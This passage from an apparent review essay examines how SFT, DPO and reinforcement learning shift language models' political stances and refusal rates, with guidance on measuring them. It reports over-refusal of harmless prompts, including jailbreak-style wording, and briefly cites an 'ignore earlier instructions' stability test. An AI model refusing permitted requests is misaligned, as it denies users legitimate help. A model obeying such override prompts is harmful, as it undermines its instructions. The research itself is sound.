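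Each SFT run started from one of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and used one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and about 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. The models' stances shifted towards those in their training data. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

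The base model measurements are less reliable because GPT-4o had to assign each response one of three stances, with no category for text that didn't answer the question. If it labeled such text neutral, the base models appeared more neutral than their real answers were, and the measured rise in neutrality under WildChat would be too small.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning with two standard datasets and three methods: DPO, a variant called SimPO that needs no reference model, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF. They conclude that this stage changed stances little or not at all, but some of the changes they measured were larger. With one of the datasets, SimPO raised support by 0.18 on immigration, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had, and by 0.27 on climate change.

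The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in style. To test whether this explained the small changes, the researchers had a Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answers were the preferred ones, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. Preference tuning can change a model's stance substantially when the paired answers take opposing stances, but the size of the change depends on the method and on the model's stance after SFT.

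### The same opinions in five training sequences

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix of opinions more tightly. From the same US polls, they chose questions where two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They trained models on 25 rewordings of each question in one half of the set, then tested them on the original questions from both halves.

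The share of answers from the first group varied across the training sets from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points. SFT trained the model to imitate those answers, and DPO trained it to prefer one group's answer to the other's. The third method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a program rewards those that choose the target option. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

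Every sequence starts with SFT because the base models could not do the test. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. This was a habit of picking "1", so Liu and colleagues did not treat the answers as opinions. Each stage before the last used an even mix, which left most models close to neutral.

The agreement score is the share of answers matching the first group, out of those matching either group. Amplification is how far this score overshoots the first group's share of the training answers. For example, after SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama scored 72%, an amplification of 12 points. The table averages the published results over the three models and three pairs of groups, for mixes from 10% to 90%, excluding 50%.

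| Training sequence | Amplification on trained questions | On new questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

A model that always sided with the majority in its training data would score +25 on this scale, and one that stayed neutral whatever the data would score −25. The negative scores for new questions therefore still show a considerable shift towards the trained opinions.

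Amplification was higher when DPO came after GRPO than when it came before in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair. Liu and colleagues suggest that running DPO first makes a model's answers so consistent that the model learns little from GRPO. If the model chooses one option 99% of the time, all eight of its answers will be the same 92% of the time, and their rewards will then barely differ.

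A separate experiment measured how easily further training could remove a preference. It started from 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democratic positions ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT on a nearly even mix of answers from both sides made all of them neutral. DPO on an even mix left them close to where they started, and the strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. When GRPO followed DPO, four of the 11 did not become neutral under any mix.

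These comparisons don't completely isolate the effects of the objectives. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. The three-stage models also had two rounds of partisan training before the final stage, while the two-stage models had one.

Training history also affected how stable the models' answers were. When prompted to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer, Llama models with a neutral first stage switched in 33% of the relevant cases. The rate was only 5% to 7% for models with a partisan first stage, even if later training had changed their preference.

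### Did the models amplify the opinions?

Part of the amplification comes from how Liu and colleagues recorded answers. They took only the most probable option, which distorts the result as greedy decoding does. A model that learned a 70–30 mix perfectly on every question would score 100%.

They repeated the analysis with full probabilities. The amplification shrank for every sequence, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. This second score has a similar flaw, because it measures which group's real distribution the model is closer to. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of the other choose "yes". A model that is trained on a 60% mix and matches it exactly, saying "yes" 60% of the time, is beyond the first group's 55% and so gets the maximum score of 100%. A fairer test would compare the training mix directly with the average probability of the first group's answer. The models that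 went through DPO put most of their probability on one option even after training on a 50/50 mix, so their lopsided answers are less likely to be an artefact of the score.

Option order is a more serious problem. When the researchers reversed the options at test time, the trend usually reversed too, so more Democratic training produced more Republican answers. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers. This could also explain some of the shift on new questions, if one group's answers tend to have higher numbers. Training with the options in random order would separate the opinion from the number.

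### Why the studies name different stages

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values, while Liu and colleagues find that DPO can change them as much as SFT does. Most of this difference comes from the preference data. Every preference pair in Liu and colleagues' study set one group's opinion against the other's, whereas the two responses in a standard pair seldom disagree about an issue. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that did disagree, DPO had a large effect too. Both teams also found that models keep some of their earlier leaning after DPO.

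Differences in training method probably explain why reinforcement learning had little effect in Bhatia and colleagues' study and more in Liu and colleagues'. Bhatia and colleagues used PPO with a penalty for moving away from the SFT checkpoint, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. Liu and colleagues used GRPO without such a penalty. The effect sizes are not comparable, because one study used free text, which allows a neutral answer, and the other used survey options that mostly force a side.

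Results from released models also suggest that the data is responsible. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) measured a bias towards harmless options across the training stages of two 32B branches of the Olmo 3 family. In the chat branch, the bias was flat from the base model through SFT and jumped at DPO. In the reasoning branch, it stayed near the base level throughout. The preference pairs compare ways of answering a user in the chat branch and the quality of reasoning in the reasoning branch. The branches also differ in their SFT data, so this comparison alone can't prove that the preference pairs caused the difference.

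Counting opinions in the training data can suggest how tuning changed a model's opinions, but can't establish it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in its SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in its DPO data. The imbalance in the SFT data is a plausible source of a left lean. The DPO figure is hard to interpret without separate counts for preferred and rejected answers.

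*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) isolates the preference stage better. It removes value-laden examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, leaving 19,748 examples, and then runs DPO separately for each value on pairs in which one answer clearly reflects that value more than the other.

### Count questions, not answers

A stance study can produce thousands of answers from a few dozen questions. Suppose it uses 50 questions about immigration, each in ten wordings, with five answers per wording, and 70% of the 2,500 answers show support. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 points. If the model always takes the same side on a given question, there are effectively only 50 observations, and the standard error is 6.5 points. The actual standard error is between these two values.

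Paraphrases are still worth including, but they are repeats of the same question. For each question, the analysis should average each checkpoint's answers across all phrasings, then subtract one checkpoint's average from the other's. The confidence interval comes from resampling whole questions, just as a word count comparison resamples whole prompts.

Researchers also need to score answers in a common direction before averaging them, because "yes" to "Should we stop immigration?" opposes immigration, while "yes" to "Should we admit more refugees?" supports it. Each topic should have similar numbers of questions where "yes" means support and where "yes" means opposition. Otherwise, a model that tuning has made more agreeable, as in the sycophancy studies, will seem to have changed its opinion.

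Studies should also report results separately by topic. Santurkar and colleagues found that two generally liberal OpenAI models gave conservative answers on religion. If tuning raised liberal answers from 50% to 70% on one topic and cut them from 50% to 30% on another, the overall average would show no change. A claim about opinions in general would require resampling topics as well as questions, and the 11 topics in *Value Drifts* are few for this.

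## What did tuning change in refusals?

A refusal is an answer that declines to do what the user asked, such as "I can't help with that". A base model that rambles when asked for a phishing email hasn't refused to write it, just as one that rambles when asked a survey question hasn't given an opinion. To find out how tuning changed refusals, researchers first have to separate them from answers that merely fail to do the task.

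### Coding the answers

In a partial refusal, a model declines a request but still does some or all of it. It might explain how phishing works but leave out the phishing email, or say "I can't" and then write the email anyway. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of whether models decline questions that an image can't answer, records partial refusals separately. Some kinds of tuning pushed refusal rates close to 100%, but many of those refusals were partial. All the main effects remained when partial refusals were excluded, and the same check would be useful in any refusal study.

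Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often one that sounds dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Counting over-refusals requires deciding which requests are harmless, and that can be harder than classifying the model's answers.

Other answers neither help nor refuse. A base model may follow a question with more questions, change the subject or repeat the request. These failures need their own category. Tuned models produce them too. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, reports that one model refused 40.5% of harmless requests after SFT and was helpful only 18% of the time. If both figures cover the same requests, about two fifths of the answers were neither refusals nor helpful.

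The easiest way to label answers as refusals is to search for stock phrases. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) counts an answer as a refusal if any of ten patterns, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", occurs in its first 300 characters. This catches most standard refusals, but it misses "That would put people in danger" and wrongly flags a base model's story that starts with "I cannot believe what happened".

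A model judge can read the whole answer, but it matters whether the judge labels refusal or harm. WildGuard, a widely used classifier, gives a separate label for each. Ettinger and colleagues use its refusal label for some of Olmo 3's safety tests and its harm label for others, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A nonsensical but harmless answer would pass a test based on the harm label even though it isn't a refusal.

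### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it flags. Its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed refusal rate combines correct flags with false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

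When a refusal classifier has the same error rates at both checkpoints, its errors make the difference in refusal rates look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier with 95% specificity and 90% sensitivity flags 5% of the base model's answers and 60% of the tuned model's. Its false positive rate is also 5%, so the base model may not have refused anything. The tuned model's true rate is the flagged rate minus the false positive rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 0.55/0.85, or about 65%. The difference is then about 65 points, not the observed 55.

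If a method for detecting refusals makes different errors on different checkpoints, it can show a change in refusal rate where there was none. Suppose an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint both refuse 40% of requests, but the DPO checkpoint is more likely to suggest a safer alternative than to say "I'm sorry". A phrase list might detect 95% of the first model's refusals and 70% of the second's. With 98% specificity for both, the observed rates would be 39% and 29%, and the 10-point drop would be due entirely to wording.

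As with opinions, researchers should check a sample of each checkpoint's answers by hand, and the sample has to be fairly large. If a classifier wrongly flags five of 100 non-refusals, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. If it also catches 90% of real refusals, an observed refusal rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 9.5%.

Lu and colleagues ran this kind of check on two versions of a small OLMo 2 model. Their phrase list agreed with WildGuard on 97% to 99% of answers, and its false alarm rates for the two versions differed by at most 0.7 points. The effect they were studying was 9.3 points when measured with the phrase list and 8.2 with WildGuard. Both methods could still miss the same polite deflections, but errors of similar size in the two versions are much less likely to distort a comparison.

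### The same requests at two checkpoints

Suppose an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint each answer the same 200 requests once:

| | DPO refuses | DPO doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| SFT refuses | 12 | 28 |
| SFT doesn't refuse | 10 | 150 |

The refusal rate falls from 20% to 11%. McNemar's test uses only the 38 requests on which the checkpoints differ. If DPO made no difference overall, each of these would be equally likely to fall in either cell, so the test asks how often 38 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 10. The answer is about 0.5% of the time. The usual approximation is:

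χ² = (28 − 10)² / (28 + 10) ≈ 8.5

The size of the change is (28 − 10)/200, or 9 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 15.

The refusal rates alone don't determine the test result. If the DPO checkpoint had refused 22 of the 40 requests that the SFT checkpoint refused, and no others, the rates would still be 20% and 11%, but the requests that only one checkpoint refused would split 18 to 0. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Studies should therefore publish all four cells. The test overstates the evidence when there are several answers per request or many requests made from one template. In those cases, shuffling or resampling whole requests (or whole templates) is safer.

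A checkpoint may show no refusals in a test even if its true refusal rate, p, is above zero. The chance of this in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, so if a checkpoint shows no refusals in 300 trials, its rate is probably below 1%. If the classifier catches only 80% of refusals, the bound rises to 3.75/n.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, shows why small tests need the bound. After one attempt at DPO, the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The exact upper bound on its refusal rate is 17%, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The result is still striking because the training metrics were almost perfect. Those metrics measure only whether refusals gained probability relative to the rejected answers in the training pairs, so the model can still write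 other answers that comply.

### Base models that already refuse

Some base models already refuse harmful requests before tuning, though many researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse only during tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, put 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions and looked for stock refusal phrases at the start of each answer. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

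False alarms probably don't explain the result, since only 3% of answers to harmless requests were flagged. Even if all of those flags were errors, and errors were equally common on harmful requests, correcting for them would lower the 48% only to about 46%.

Deciding what counts as a refusal is a bigger problem. Some of the answers were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which a model claims it doesn't understand the task or can't do it. In a follow-up test, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. With a system message describing a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, but a number of these refusals were incompetent. Counting only objections to harm would give lower figures.

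Two of the three original base models may also have learned to refuse from chatbot text in their pretraining data. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half the requests, often briefly and bluntly.

Later work on a more open model found much less refusal before tuning. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gave 60 harmful requests to each checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B. The base model seldom refused, but the SFT checkpoint and all later ones refused nearly every request, so most of the change in this model appeared at SFT. The requests were too easy to show what DPO and RLVR added, because the refusal rate could hardly rise after SFT.

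### Refusals after each stage

A single safety score may not show which refusals changed. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and the reported accuracy combines them. Lambert and colleagues report that Tülu 3 8B scored 90.4 after SFT, 92.4 after DPO and 93.3 for the final model. The improvement could come from answering more safe prompts, refusing more unsafe ones, or both.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also report refusal rates separately for 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. All the prompts use the elaborate wording of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into complying. The table shows the percentage refused after SFT, after DPO and in the final model.

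| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 80.9 → 72.5 → 69.1 | 11.9 → 3.6 → 2.0 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 83.5 → 51.5 → 60.5 | 13.1 → 0.4 → 1.2 |
| Think 7B | 23.4 → 27.5 → 39.0 | 0.9 → 1.5 → 1.2 |
| Think 32B (version 3.0) | 17.6 → 17.5 → 25.6 | 0.8 → 0.4 → 0.3 |

In the Instruct models, DPO reduced both kinds of refusal. At 7B, refusals of harmless prompts fell from about 30 to 9. If we treat the published averages as a single run, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001 even in the least favourable case, where no prompt was refused at both checkpoints. But the final 2% is only five prompts, and a classifier with 98% specificity could produce that many false positives.

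The 7B Instruct model's SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint. Relative to that checkpoint, the stage raised the refusal rate by about 58 points on harmful prompts and 11 points on harmless ones. Part of this increase may come from the change in format, because Think models write out their reasoning before they answer.

DPO raised the 7B Instruct model's safety score on HarmBench from 87.7 to 94.3, although the model refused fewer of the harmful jailbreaks. These results don't conflict, because the two tests use different requests and labels, and a model can score well on HarmBench by giving a safe answer instead of refusing.

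In Apertus 1.5, preference tuning instead increased refusals. Xu and colleagues measured refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The refusal rate rose from 3.6% after SFT to 81.5% in the finished 8B model, and from 2.9% to 67.6% in the 70B model. Most of the rise came during DPO. Xu and colleagues treat these figures as a trend rather than as absolute rates of over-refusal, because some of the prompts are reasonable to refuse.

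The contrast with Olmo 3 is surprising because the prompts for Apertus's DPO stage came from Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data. But Xu and colleagues discarded the original answers and labels. In the last round of DPO, the model wrote new answers and a Qwen model picked the best and worst by helpfulness alone. The Qwen model may have rated a refusal as more helpful than an answer when a prompt sounded dangerous. Having it score both refusals and answers to the same borderline prompts would test this. The two projects also used different over-refusal tests, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable.

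### Which data creates over-refusal?

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tests the SFT data more directly. It trained versions of a 7B model on the same kind of instruction data, with refusals removed, and added different parts of a safety dataset to each. It then tested them on jailbreak-style prompts.

| Safety examples added | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
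| All, including harmless requests | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Harmful requests in plain wording only | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Harmful requests in jailbreak wording only | 1.0% | 54.8% |

When trained on only harmful examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts. The last two rows show that this over-refusal appeared when the model had seen jailbreak wording paired only with refusals, but not when its harmful examples were plainly worded. The model had apparently learned to treat the wording as a reason to refuse. Adding harmless requests in the same style, paired with helpful answers, nearly eliminated over-refusal and raised the success rate of harmful prompts by only 1.5 points.

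*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Its preference pairs for those prompts therefore rank a helpful answer above a refusal.

Training unrelated to safety can also change refusals. Lu and colleagues gave versions of OLMo 2 1B the same SFT, which included refusals, and then DPO on general preferences for helpfulness. DPO lowered refusals of harmful requests by an average of 32 points across three tests in the version that had seen only ordinary web text just before SFT. A separate reinforcement learning run, which only taught the model to find greatest common divisors, lowered them by 17 points.

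Another version was trained on text about safety in the last 500 million tokens before SFT. After SFT, it refused no more often than the web version, but DPO then lowered its refusal rate by only 24 points.

By contrast, Apertus 70B's refusals on OR-Bench rose from 2.9% to 24.7% during RLVR. Neither result could be predicted by searching the stage's training data for refusals.

### Willingness and wording

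A keyness list can't distinguish a model that refuses less often from one that refuses in different words. Suppose an SFT checkpoint refuses 20% of requests and uses "sorry" in 90% of its refusals, so the word appears in 18% of its answers. That figure falls to 6% if the next stage lowers the refusal rate to 6.7% without changing the wording, or if the model still refuses 20% of requests but includes the word in only 30% of its refusals.

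A study should therefore report the refusal rate first, then compare wording on the requests that both checkpoints refused. The comparison then covers the same topics for both checkpoints, but it leaves out requests that only one of them refused.

The Hausa study found that when a model refuses and how well it words its refusals can change separately. DPO lowered refusals of harmless requests from 40.5% to 11.0%, while the model still refused every harmful request. But the wording got worse. After SFT, about a third of refusals were of medium or high linguistic quality, while after DPO, 94% to 95% were of low quality. The paper concludes that SFT taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when. It attributes DPO's effect to training pairs in which a refusal is marked as better than compliance. Such pairs could explain why the model kept refusing harmful requests, but not why it refused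 fewer harmless ones.

When refusals open with stock phrases, those phrases stand out in a word list. Labunets found that OLMo 2 1B's own refusals began in far fewer ways than those in a safety dataset. "I'm sorry" could therefore top a keyness list after SFT even if the model had learned little else about refusing.

### Does a model that refuses recognise harm?

Refusal rates can't answer this question, because a model can learn to refuse without learning anything about harm. In another experiment, Labunets trained OLMo 2 1B on 40 harmless chemistry questions paired with refusals, until it refused at least 60% of them. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that a model could pass all of the paper's measures by refusing everything.

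Comparing refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests helps, but the two rates often move together. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) followed several models through SFT and DPO. In its Llama model, DPO raised refusals of harmful requests from 92.8% to 96.2% and of harmless ones from 22.0% to 31.3%. In its 7B Qwen model, DPO lowered refusals of harmful requests from 92.4% to 89.5% and of harmless ones from 18.6% to 13.7%. We would expect this if DPO mainly changed how readily each model refuses rather than how well it tells the requests apart. Similarly, the version of OLMo 2 trained on safety text kept more of its refusals than the web version did, on both harmful and harmless requests. WildGuard's harm label showed at most a weak difference between the two versions' answers.

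A better test varies harm and wording separately, by writing both harmful and harmless requests in two styles, plainly and as jailbreaks. If refusals depend on the wording, the model has learned a surface form. If they depend on the harm in both styles, the model can use information about harm, at least for the kinds of request tested.

A model may recognise that a request is dangerous and answer it anyway, so compliance doesn't show that it failed to recognise the harm. Asking each checkpoint to classify the same requests without carrying them out would help separate recognition from willingness, although a base model may fail at classification for the same reasons it fails to answer the requests.
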